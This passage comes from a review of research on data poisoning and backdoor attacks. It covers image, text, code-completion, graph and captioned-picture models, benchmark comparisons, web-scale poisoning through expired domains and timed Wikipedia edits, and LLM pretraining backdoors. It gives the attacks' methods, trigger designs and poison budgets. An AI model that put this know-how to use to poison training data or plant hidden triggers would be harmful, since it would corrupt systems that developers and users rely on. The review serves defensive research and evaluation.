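| Trigger | Stop signs with the trigger read as speed limits | Average accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | – | 90.0% | 88.3% |
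| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

As a side effect, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell by 3.6 to 12 points, a drop hidden by the averages. A customer who checked only the average would probably accept these networks, but one who had a clean network to compare them with, class by class, might become suspicious.

Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, though this result comes from a single photograph.

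They did not report how many of the sign pictures they had poisoned. An outsider has more reason than a contractor to keep that number small. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, repeated the basic attack on CIFAR-10 and found that about 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the training set, were enough to plant the backdoor.

### A pair of glasses

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed a much weaker attacker, who can insert a few labelled pictures but knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data. This could be an insider on a data-collection team who wants the company's face-recognition system to misidentify them as a colleague with access to more rooms.

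In the simplest attack, the trigger was one photograph of a face. Chen and colleagues added slight random noise to five copies of it, labeled them with another person's name, and inserted them into a dataset of about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. In all ten runs, the trained model gave that name to the photograph and to new noisy copies of it every time. The backdoor worked only for near-copies of that photograph.

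A glasses trigger has to work on many different faces because anyone can put on glasses. With 57 poisoned examples, an attack using medium-sized sunglasses succeeded about 90% of the time. Accuracy on clean faces stayed between 97.5% and 98%, compared with 97.83% for an unpoisoned model.

To make the poisons less obvious, Chen and colleagues blended the glasses into the face:

$$x'=\alpha k+(1-\alpha)x$$

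Here $x$ is a pixel of the face, $k$ is the corresponding pixel of the glasses, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the glasses show. The poisons used $\alpha=0.2$, so the glasses were only faintly visible. When the backdoor is used, the attacker wears the glasses normally, so $\alpha=1$. With 57 poisons, purple sunglasses still succeeded more than 90% of the time, but a large pair with black frames succeeded only 7.25% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses worked better because they cover more of the area around the eyes. With 577 poisons, every pair they tried succeeded more than 90% of the time.

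The 57 poisons were few compared with the 600,000 pictures, but they all carried one person's label. People in the dataset had fewer than 500 pictures each on average, so 57 poisons would be about a tenth of a typical person's pictures. Training also drew the same number of pictures of each person in every pass, so the size of the rest of the dataset offered little protection.

Real glasses gave mixed results. Five friends of the researchers wore sunglasses and reading glasses in front of a camera, at five angles each. Digitally edited poisons were not enough, so to test each person, Chen and colleagues added real photographs of the other four to the training set. With 40 poisons, the sunglasses worked in every photograph of two people, but some photographs of the other three failed even with 200. Reading glasses were less reliable, although after 80 poisons at least one angle worked for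 each person, and an attacker may be able to try several angles.

### Poisons with correct labels

All these poisons carry false labels. An attacker can avoid false labels by putting the trigger only on pictures that already belong to the chosen class, but this worked poorly when Turner and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10, as the second row of the sticker example suggests it would. Even with a quarter of the class poisoned, or 1,250 pictures, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one of the ten classes. The network mostly ignored the trigger because it could recognise the pictures without it.

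Turner and colleagues therefore made the pictures harder to recognise before adding the trigger, as in the third row. One method used a generative adversarial network, a model that produces realistic images, to blend each picture slightly towards another class. The other, which worked better, searched for a small change that would confuse a separately trained classifier:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=\arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_2\le\varepsilon}L\bigl(f(x';\theta),\,y\bigr)$$

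Here $y$ is the correct label, which the poison keeps. The limit was $\varepsilon=300$ for the whole picture, equivalent to changing each of its 3,072 colour values by about 5 out of 255. All the inspected pictures still matched their labels. With 75 such poisons, the attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the classes.

The blended pictures may have done worse because they were often blurry. If a picture shows hardly anything recognisable, the network can classify it with only a weak link between the trigger and the label. A picture with features of a wrong class requires a link strong enough to override them, which the attacker needs when the trigger later appears on a clear picture of something else.

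To check this account, Turner and colleagues removed the trigger from the poisoned images and measured the network's loss on them throughout training. The loss stayed high, so the network was classifying the poisoned images by their trigger. When they poisoned every image of a class, the network failed on the entire class whenever the trigger was missing.

The trigger, a black-and-white pattern three pixels wide, was still easy to see, and random cropping and flipping made it almost useless when it appeared in only one corner. Turner and colleagues repeated the pattern in all four corners and made it fainter, changing pixel values by only 16. This version needed at least 300 poisoned images, or 0.6% of the training set. Whenever the faint trigger succeeded more than 20% of the time, showing the full-strength pattern after training raised the success rate to nearly 100%.

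### Keeping the trigger out of the training data

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, removed the visible trigger from the poisons altogether. In one of their tests, the attacker wants a coffee pot with a certain coloured patch to pass as a Scottish deerhound. Each poison is a picture of a deerhound with the correct label, but its features resemble those of a coffee pot with the patch:

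$$z=\arg\min_{x}\;\|\phi(x)-\phi(\tilde c)\|^2\quad\text{where}\quad\|x-d\|_\infty<\varepsilon$$

Here $z$ is the poison, $d$ the original deerhound picture, $\tilde c$ the patched coffee pot and $\phi$ the feature extractor. The bound $\varepsilon$ was 16 out of 255. This is the feature collision of Shafahi and colleagues, except that a patched picture replaces the single target.

A single collision would work for only one coffee pot with the patch in one place, so the algorithm picks new coffee pots and new patch positions at every step. It pairs each patched picture with the nearest poison in feature space, then moves every poison slightly towards its paired picture. The features of the finished poisons end up spread among those of patched coffee pots in general.

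Saha and colleagues added 100 poisoned pictures to 800 clean pictures of the attacker's class and trained the last layer of a two-class classifier. Averaged over ten pairs of classes, accuracy on patched pictures fell from 98.7% to 43.7%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 99.3% to 98.2%. The basic attack, which uses visible patches and false labels, lowered accuracy on patched pictures to 42.4%, so hiding the trigger barely weakened the attack.

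A classifier with only two classes is an easy test, however. With 1,000 classes, the attack succeeded 36% of the time using 400 poisoned examples and 63% of the time using 1,000. It was also weaker when the victim retrained three layers instead of one, because the extra retraining changed the features that the poisoned examples had been made to match. *Sleeper Agent* (2021) later made hidden triggers work in networks trained from scratch.

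### Changing only the labels

In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) showed that a labeller can plant a backdoor by changing only the labels, even though the trigger never appears in the training images.

Their attack, FLIP, begins with an ordinary backdoored network that the attacker trains privately on pictures with the trigger. The attacker saves its parameters $\theta_k$ at many points during training, and then looks for labels that would push a network the same way using clean pictures alone. Starting from $\theta_k$, one gradient step on the poisoned pictures leads to $\theta_{k+1}$. Another step, on clean versions of the same pictures with adjusted labels, leads to $\theta'_{k+1}$. The attacker adjusts the labels to minimise

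$$\frac{\|\theta_{k+1}-\theta'_{k+1}\|^2}{\|\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k\|^2}$$

The denominator keeps the large steps early in training from dominating. At this stage each label is a set of probabilities. Finally, the attacker picks the pictures whose adjusted labels most strongly favour a wrong class and labels them as that class.

Changing 1,000 CIFAR-10 labels, or 2% of the total, produced a backdoor that worked 99.4% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points. Jha and colleagues also tried simply relabelling pictures that happen to resemble the trigger, but this was much less effective. Checking the wrong labels could reveal the attack, but crowdsourced labels also contain many honest mistakes, so a small group of colluding workers might not stand out.

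The same idea threatens distillation, in which a developer trains a new "student" network on the answers of an existing "teacher". A version of FLIP that adjusts the teacher's probabilities passed a backdoor to the student. Distillation had previously seemed safe if the pictures were clean. In one test, a teacher with an ordinary backdoor responded to the trigger 99.8% of the time, and its student only 0.2%.

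### Backdoors in downloaded networks

Gu and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor would survive transfer learning. They took a backdoored network for American traffic signs, kept its early layers, and retrained the last three from scratch on clean pictures of Swedish signs.

The new network, derived from the backdoored one, was slightly more accurate on clean signs than a network derived from one without a backdoor (74.9% against 72.7%). On signs with the trigger, a sticker, its accuracy was 61.6%, against 70.2% for the other network. Its early layers still responded to the sticker, which disrupted the new last layers. The attacker could cause more errors this way but could not choose which wrong answer the network gave.

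Gu and colleagues strengthened the effect by finding the neurons that responded only to the trigger and multiplying their input weights by 20. Accuracy on signs with the trigger dropped to 45.1%, and accuracy on clean signs to 68.3%. The 25% drop in their abstract matches this version of the attack, in which the attacker must be able to edit the network directly.

More elaborate attacks designed the trigger so that any picture containing it would have almost the same features as clean pictures of the chosen class. According to Goldblum and colleagues, these attacks still worked if the victim froze most of the layers, but not if the victim retrained the whole network on clean data.

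This would not happen in the two-feature classifier, because training on clean signs never changes the sticker's weight. In a deep network, the trigger has no separate weight and acts through parameters that also process ordinary pictures. Retraining for a new task changes those parameters, and no clean example trains the network to keep its response to the trigger, so the response tends to fade. Developers who froze the early layers to save computation did not get this protection.

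### Text, code and graphs

Text classifiers have the same weakness. Goldblum and colleagues describe attacks in which a small change of phrasing reliably activates the backdoor. The poisoned examples may have to be natural, grammatical sentences, which restricts the attacker more than changing pixels in an image does. Hidden-trigger attacks also exist for text, using poisoned sentences that contain none of the trigger's words.

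In code completion, the attacker may not need to alter the input. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) poisoned tools that suggest the next piece of code to a programmer. The trigger was an ordinary situation, such as choosing an encryption mode. The tool then suggested ECB, an insecure mode that encrypts each block of data separately, so identical blocks look identical after encryption.

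Code-completion tools learn from thousands of public repositories, and the owner of any one of them can change its contents. Schuster and colleagues designed an attack on these tools that targets a single project. Their poisoned files paired an insecure suggestion with text typical of that project, and a secure suggestion with everything else. In one test, the chance that the tool's first suggestion was ECB, an insecure encryption mode, rose from 0% to 73% in the chosen project and stayed near zero elsewhere. An untargeted attack raised it from 0% to 100% everywhere. In both cases, the attacker trained the model directly on the poisoned files, which is easier than getting them into a large training set.

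Graph neural networks classify networks of connected items. In *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2020) attacked three of these classifiers. One detected fake Twitter users from the pattern of who follows whom among a user's contacts. The trigger was a small random network, which the attacker inserted by picking some of the accounts and replacing the connections among them with those of the trigger.

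Zhang and colleagues added a trigger to 5% of the training graphs and gave those graphs the attacker's label. The backdoor then worked 75–82% of the time, and accuracy on clean graphs fell by two or three points. That success rate should be compared with a baseline of 19–40%, which is how often clean models gave the attacker's label with no trigger present, because the classifiers were not very accurate. The trigger was also large, requiring the attacker to rearrange the connections among 13 of the 63 accounts in a typical Twitter graph.

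### Triggers that vary

Zhang and colleagues also tried drawing a new random trigger for every graph, keeping only its size and density constant. On the Twitter data, the attack succeeded 81% of the time, against 82% with a fixed trigger. They suspect that the random triggers were similar enough in structure for the model to treat them as the same trigger. If so, the model had learned a general property, such as an unusually dense cluster, rather than an exact pattern.

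Later attacks tailored the trigger to each input. *Graph Neural Backdoor* (2024), a survey, describes an attack that trains a trigger generator alongside the victim's model to produce a different small graph as the trigger for each input graph. The attacker must control training, so supplying data alone is not enough.

*Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes an attack that alters randomly chosen nodes, regardless of how they are connected. The number of nodes depends on the size of the graph. For some data, changing only the nodes' attributes was enough. To keep the changes small, the method also measures how similar each altered graph is to the original. A defender who searches the training data for one repeated pattern could easily miss such a trigger. Zhang and colleagues note that in image classification, triggers that vary had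 already got past the leading defences.

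## How well did the attacks work when tested under equal conditions?

The researchers who invented each attack also designed its tests, so the reported success rates are hard to compare. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues tested four attacks under the same conditions: feature collision, Convex Polytope, the clean-label backdoor of Turner and colleagues, and the hidden-trigger backdoor of Saha and colleagues. They presented the results at a NeurIPS workshop and published a longer version in 2021 that added Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew. Tom Goldstein, one of the five authors, had co-written the papers that introduced feature collision and Convex Polytope, so his group was partly testing its own attacks.

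### Repeating the original experiments

Many of the original experiments were small. On CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues ran 30 trials per experiment, Zhu and colleagues 50, and Saha and colleagues only 10. If an attack's true success rate is $p$, the rate measured in $N$ trials will typically miss it by about one standard error:

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

For an attack that works half the time, this is 16 percentage points with 10 trials and 5 points with 100.

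Schwarzschild and colleagues ran most of their tests 100 times. For each trial, they randomly chose the target, which class and pictures to poison, and which of ten trained copies of the network to use. They first recreated each attack's original setting as closely as they could, then changed one condition at a time. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

| Condition | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
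|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setting | 92% | 88% | 86% | 59% |
| Ordinary training with augmentation | 51% | 12–19% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% (as in the original) | 80% | 18% |
| Perturbation bound of 8 out of 255 | 7% | 80% | 10% | 56% |
| Target image flipped | 7% | 40% | – | – |
| Black-box victim | 4% | 16% | 86% (as in the original) | 2% |

Data augmentation made the attacks much less successful. Feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 51%, and Convex Polytope's fell from 88% to 19% according to the main text, or to 12% according to the appendix.

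The clean-label backdoor's fall to a 1% success rate is less informative, because Schwarzschild and colleagues put the trigger in only one corner and did not test the four-corner version that Turner and colleagues had designed to survive augmentation.

The perturbation bound mattered most for feature collision, which originally had no strict limit on how far a pixel could change. One of its poisoned images, made from a picture of a cat, was unrecognisable. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that a bound of 8 significantly weakened every attack, but Convex Polytope lost only eight points and the hidden-trigger backdoor only three.

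Flipping the target image left to right stood in for photographing the same object again. A flip is a milder change than a new angle or different light, but feature collision worked only 7% of the time on flipped targets.

Some corrections made little difference or even helped the attacker. The original teams had mostly tested one pair of classes each, which could have made their attacks look more effective, but feature collision succeeded 92% of the time on random pairs and 80% on its original pair. The early tests of transfer learning were also unrealistic, because the victim adapted a network using the same CIFAR-10 pictures the network had been trained on. When Schwarzschild and colleagues used a network trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 different classes, Convex Polytope succeeded every time.

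They also concluded that models trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method for image networks, are harder to poison than models trained with Adam, the variant used in two of the original papers. Their figures are mixed. With augmentation, Convex Polytope succeeded less often against SGD than against Adam (12% versus 37%), but feature collision succeeded more often (51% versus 42%).

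### A common benchmark

Schwarzschild and colleagues then set up a standard test, with code that anyone can use to test a new attack. It runs every attack on the same 100 random choices of target and pictures to poison, and each attack may change each pixel value by at most 8. A backdoor attack may use any five-by-five-pixel patch as its trigger.

In the transfer-learning test, the victim freezes a network trained on CIFAR-100 and trains a new last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of which are poisons. The attacker has a ResNet-18. The white-box victim uses the same network, while the black-box victims use other designs, VGG11 and MobileNetV2. In the from-scratch test, the victim trains a new network on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, including 500 poisons, and the score is an average over the three designs.

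The longer version also used TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes (unrelated to the withdrawn Tiny Images). The table combines the from-scratch TinyImageNet results with the CIFAR-10 scores that Schwarzschild and colleagues list on the benchmark's results page.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 transfer, white-box | CIFAR-10 transfer, black-box | CIFAR-10 from scratch | TinyImageNet from scratch |
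|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 4% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 44% |
| Witches' Brew | – | – | 26% | 32% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% | 0% |

When models were trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, five of the six attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time, which is close to no effect. A clean ResNet-18 is right about 95% of the time on this dataset, so it would give any particular false label about 0.6% of the time if its mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. The comparison is somewhat unfair to feature collision and Convex Polytope, which were designed for transfer learning.

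Bullseye Polytope's jump from 2.3% on CIFAR-10 to 44% on TinyImageNet is harder to explain. The type of network may be part of the reason, since the TinyImageNet victims were all VGG16 models. When Geiping and colleagues had earlier tried the Bullseye objective within their own framework, it succeeded 79% of the time on a small six-layer network, though with a looser bound, and less than 4% of the time on ResNet-18. The TinyImageNet scores also come from only 25 trials each. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 11 and Witches' Brew in 8, which is too small a difference to rank them.

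### Why Witches' Brew has several scores

"Witches' Brew" reports a success rate of 30% to 41% for its attack on the benchmark's CIFAR-10 test, while the benchmark's own page lists 26%. The difference comes partly from how the attacker made the poisons.

| Poisons made on | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 (benchmark's page) | 45% | 25% | 8% | 26% |
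| One ResNet-18 (Witches' Brew paper) | 45% | 36% | 8% | 29.7% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% | 33% |
| Two networks of each design | 49% | 38% | 35% | 40.7% |

When the attacker uses a single network, the two papers disagree only about MobileNetV2. That eleven-point gap could be chance, since it is less than two standard errors for two sets of 100 trials. The attacker got the highest score by making the poisons on all three designs that the victims used, so none of the designs was unfamiliar. Adding three more ResNet-18s did not improve the result on VGG11. The 8% figure is probably more relevant for an attacker who has to guess the victim's design.

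### Is 1% of the data a large budget?

Researchers usually state the poison budget as a percentage of the training set, which treats 5 poisons among 500 pictures as equivalent to 500 among 50,000. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested that assumption by running each attack in its original setting with 1% of the data poisoned, while varying the dataset's size.

| Poisons / training pictures | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
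|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 500 | 46% | 100% | 6% | 26% |
| 50 / 5,000 | 63% | 88% | 10% | 50% |
| 100 / 10,000 | 72% | 82% | 4% | 55% |
| 300 / 30,000 | 72% | 55% | 30% | 59% |
| 500 / 50,000 | 78% | 26% | 92% | 53% |

Convex Polytope ranks as the best attack and the clean-label backdoor as the worst when the dataset has 500 pictures. The ranking is reversed with 50,000 pictures, even when the same percentage of them is poisoned.

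A likely reason is that the percentage combines the number of poisons with the number of clean pictures that counteract them. A network may need a minimum number of examples to learn a trigger, so a backdoor benefits from more poisons. Convex Polytope's poisons have to outweigh clean pictures with features close to the target's, and a larger dataset contains more such pictures. The pattern also depends on the rest of the set-up. Under the conditions of the transfer benchmark, the clean-label backdoor's success rate did not exceed 5% at any dataset size.

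The percentage also doesn't show that the poisons make up a tenth of one class in both CIFAR-10 tests. To see whether an outsider could poison that much of a class, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names and counted how many of the first 100 results came from the same source. The largest source supplied between 5 pictures (for "frog") and 14 (for "dog"). They therefore consider a tenth of a class a large amount of poison. In a dataset with 1,000 equally sized classes, a tenth of one class would be 0.01% of the data, far below the percentages in most poisoning papers.

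In later experiments on language models, the number of poisoned documents needed for an attack stayed nearly constant as the dataset grew, so percentages are misleading there too. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) still recorded the amount of poison in each study as a percentage.

### Exaggerated, or just early?

Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded in 2020 that many of the attacks "do not pose a practical threat". They attributed the impressive published results largely to inconsistent experiments. The black-box scores are the strongest support for this view, because an outsider seldom knows which network the victim will train. When the attacker made the poisons on a single network, no attack in the CIFAR-10 transfer test succeeded as often as 10% of the time against an unfamiliar network. This includes Bullseye Polytope, which succeeded 85%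 of the time against a familiar one. Convex Polytope reached 12.5% with poisons made on several networks.

In the same conclusion, they called the advancement of these methods "inevitable", and the scores soon began to improve. The first version of the paper tested four attacks and found that none had significant success when models were trained from scratch. Before the end of the year, Witches' Brew, whose poisons could still work after data augmentation, reached 26% on the same test.

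Older attacks could also be improved. Schwarzschild and colleagues raised the number of feature-collision poisons in the transfer test from 25 to 100. Black-box success was 5% when the poisons were made on one network and 33% when they were made on several at once. With 250 poisons, an entire class, success for the multi-network version reached 69%.

In 2020, published success rates exaggerated what an outsider could do to an unfamiliar system by controlling a small share of its data. But a low score in a test meant only that one attack had failed under certain conditions. It was weak evidence that the system was safe from an attacker who prepared for those conditions.

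### Later benchmarks

Xu and colleagues reused the benchmark's code in 2025 to study how much the choice of target matters. They left 1,135 of their 9,000 combinations of picture and false label out of one analysis because a clean model already gave the false label, so the attack would have appeared to succeed without any poison. They also found that the gap in success between easy and hard targets widens as less of the data is poisoned. For pictures of dogs, gradient matching with 1% of the data poisoned worked almost every time on easy and hard targets alike. With 0.1%, it succeeded 66% of the time on the easiest pictures and 26% on the hardest.

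Backdoor research grew faster than efforts to check it. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) implemented 20 attacks and 32 defences and evaluated 11,492 pairings of the two. It left out methods that had too many settings or gave different results when rerun with the same settings. The results of the remaining attacks still varied considerably from run to run, depending on which images happened to be poisoned. The choice of images mattered more when 1% of the data was poisoned than when 10% was.

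More poison did not always help the attacker. Wu and colleagues retrained backdoored models on a small set of clean pictures, a common way to remove a backdoor. As the share of poisoned training data increased, the attack's success rate after retraining first rose and then fell sharply. They suggest that heavily poisoned models had learned the clean pictures less well, so retraining changed them more and erased more of the backdoor.

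Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, published between 2018 and 2025 at leading conferences. About 80% came with code, but the tests were narrow. About 73% of the defences were tested only on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The five attacks that the papers used most often all dated from 2021 or earlier. By Abad and colleagues' count, 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence, although they complain that researchers almost never test against such attacks.

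They also ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own. When they repeated one backdoor attack ten times against each defence, its success rate varied widely for more than half the defences, so a single run could easily be misleading. They used every defence with its default settings, so they admit that their results probably understate how well some of them can work.

Abad and colleagues wanted to compare attacks at equal shares of poisoned data, but a clean-label attack can use only pictures from one class. A whole class is 1% of CIFAR-100, and in the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, a whole class was too small to match the share poisoned in the other attacks.

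The field still lacks common standards for testing attacks. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes the research as fragmented and calls for shared datasets, metrics and protocols, much as Schwarzschild and colleagues had five years earlier. Some areas have since gained their own benchmarks. One, also titled *SoK* (2025), covers more than 32 attacks and defences in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. Other comparisons remain small. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tests two attacks and leaves clean-label poisoning to future work.

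## Can an outsider poison data scraped from the web?

The open problems that Goldblum and colleagues listed in 2020 included attacks at industrial scale and attacks by someone who knows little about the dataset or even the exact task of the victim's model. Much of this difficulty has since gone away for scraped data. Nobody checks most scraped examples, so an attacker can post a picture of a dog with a caption about a boat without having to hide the mismatch in carefully altered pixels. The attacker still has to get the poisoned examples into the dataset, and their effect has to last through the rest of training.

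### Poisons that never mention their trigger

In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) attacked a classifier that labels sentences as positive or negative. They wanted it to label any sentence that mentioned "James Bond: No Time to Die" as positive. Ordinary users already write this trigger phrase, so the attacker never has to change the input.

The simple way to do this is to add negative sentences about the film labelled "positive". Fifty of these in a training set of 67,439 worked every time. But a victim who noticed the odd behaviour could search the data for the film's name and delete the added sentences. Wallace and colleagues therefore made poisons that share no words with the trigger phrase.

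Their method resembles MetaPoison but looks one training step ahead instead of two. It starts from a sentence that contains the phrase, simulates a training step on it, and estimates which replacement word would most reduce the attacker's loss on other sentences about the film. It keeps replacing words until none of the phrase remains. One result was "J flows brilliant is great".

With 50 of these concealed poisons, the classifier labelled 49% of negative sentences about the film as positive. Its accuracy on ordinary sentences fell by at most 0.1 percentage points. The same approach worked less well on a language model that Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned on about 50,000 Reddit comments. With 150 concealed poisons, nearly 20% of the model's continuations of "Apple iPhone" were negative.

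The attack needed very few examples, but it did not solve the problem of the attacker's limited knowledge, because it used batches of the victim's own training data to compute the poisons.

### Three pictures in three million

A simpler attack worked on models that learn from captioned pictures. The best known of these, OpenAI's CLIP, consists of two networks. One turns a picture $a$ into a list of features $f(a)$, and the other turns a caption $b$ into a list $g(b)$ of the same length. Training makes the two lists similar when the caption belongs to the picture and dissimilar when it does not. To classify a new picture $x$, the developer writes one caption $t_i$ for each possible label, such as "a photo of a cat", and the model picks the closest:

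$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_i\;\langle f(x),\,g(t_i)\rangle$$

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, added copies of the target picture with captions about something else, such as basketball, without optimising any pixels. They varied the captions because the model can fit a single false pair by changing the features of either the picture or the caption. With several captions, it is easier to change the picture's features than those of all the captions.

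When three of the 3 million pictures in the Conceptual Captions dataset were poisoned, a model trained on it gave the target picture the attacker's chosen label, out of 1,000 possible labels, 40% of the time. In a dataset five times as large, 15 poisoned pictures succeeded 20% of the time. A backdoor attack needed more poisoned pictures, succeeding half the time with 300 that carried a small patch. Earlier clean-label attacks had needed to poison about 1% of the data, which for CLIP's training set would have meant altering a million pictures or more.

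Carlini and Terzis also varied the size of the dataset while keeping the number of poisons fixed. They measured the backdoor's strength by how similar the model's features became for any two pictures with the patch. By this measure, 300 poisons worked equally well among 50,000 pictures and among 3 million. With 75 poisons, the effect stayed steady up to a million pictures and then weakened. These results supported Schwarzschild and colleagues' objection to stating poison budgets as percentages. Larger models were also easier to backdoor. The attack worked consistently on a network with 30 million parameters but never on one with 1 million.

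### Links that change and snapshots that can be timed

In all these experiments, the researchers put the poisons into the dataset themselves. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could do it.

One attack targets datasets that consist of links. LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned pictures, contains only the web addresses and captions, because copying the pictures would have raised problems of storage, privacy and copyright. Each user downloads the pictures separately, so a picture that was harmless when it was indexed may have been replaced by the time someone trains on it. Web domains expire when their owners stop paying, and anyone can then buy them and decide what appears at the old addresses.

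Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. On the day COYO-700M came out, 0.1% of its pictures were already on expired domains, which would have cost less than $1,000 in total. To see whether anyone still downloaded such datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought a few of the expired domains, served no pictures from them, and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

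An attacker who buys a domain cannot change the captions, which are fixed in the published list. To test whether this matters, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M, choosing ones whose captions already suited the attack. The model they trained on it gave the target picture the attacker's label 60% of the time. In a second test, they tried to make a safety filter mark a harmless picture as indecent, and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

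The other route is through sites that anyone can edit. Volunteers often undo vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, so an edit made at a random moment would seldom reach a training set. But developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia makes on a predictable schedule. If an attacker edits a page just before it is copied, the snapshot keeps the false text even after a volunteer removes it from the live page. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits that an attacker could get malicious text into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

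For ethical reasons, they made no edits to test this. They warned that limits on editing speed and bans on offending accounts would probably keep a real attacker well below 6.5%. The figure is better read as the share of articles open to attack than as the amount one person could poison.

Carlini and colleagues informed the maintainers of all ten datasets studied. The maintainers of six then added checksums, which let a user detect a changed picture, and the most popular download tool gained an option to verify them. Three large datasets published after the first version of the paper still came without checksums. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness in the snapshots. One proposed remedy was to hold each snapshot for a day while trusted volunteers undo bad edits. Carlini and colleagues estimated that moderators would catch 90% of malicious edits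 with a one-day delay, compared with 50% with a five-minute delay.

They had no comparable remedy for general web crawls, which have no moderators and no trusted original to compare a page with.

### Poisoning a language model from the start

A chatbot's training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of mostly scraped text. In post-training, the developer turns it into an assistant, using sample answers and comparisons between better and worse answers. Developers often check post-training data closely, so an outsider has a better chance of poisoning the pretraining data. However, post-training may then erase the effect.

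Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether the effects of poisoned pre-training data persist after post-training. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which came from poisoned documents that looked like chat transcripts, and then post-trained the models on clean data. The table shows the four behaviours they tried to implant, each in separate models.

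| Behaviour | Needs a trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Answering with gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of answers were gibberish |
| Repeating the prompt, which may contain private text | Yes | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable rise in unsafe answers |
| Preferring a chosen product or a false fact | No | Consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

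The gibberish attack still worked when poisoned text made up 0.001% of the tokens. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced no more gibberish than clean ones.

The poisoning's failure to make the models comply with harmful requests is harder to interpret. The trigger did change their answers to these requests, but often into incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, trained on only about 5% of the data in a full run, may not have been capable enough to learn such a complicated response.

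The attack on preferences and facts is in one respect the most troubling of the four, because it affects every user who asks the question. Alber and colleagues found a similar effect in medicine when they replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Nature Medicine, 2025). The poisoned models were more likely to repeat medical errors, but they scored as well as clean models on the usual medical benchmarks.

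Zhang and colleagues thought an outsider could control 0.1% of the data. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of their source data, so poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia would affect nearly 0.3% of the total. This calculation accepts the 6.5% estimate despite the warnings attached to it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) adds that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in a modern pretraining dataset. At that share, poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia would affect about 0.004% of the documents. An attacker would also need a billion poisoned tokens to make up 0.1% of a trillion-token dataset. If an attack needed a fixed percentage, larger models would be safer simply because they train on more text.

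### 250 documents

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published evidence against that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters.

They used about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and double that number of tokens, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisons into each dataset at random places and repeated every combination three times.

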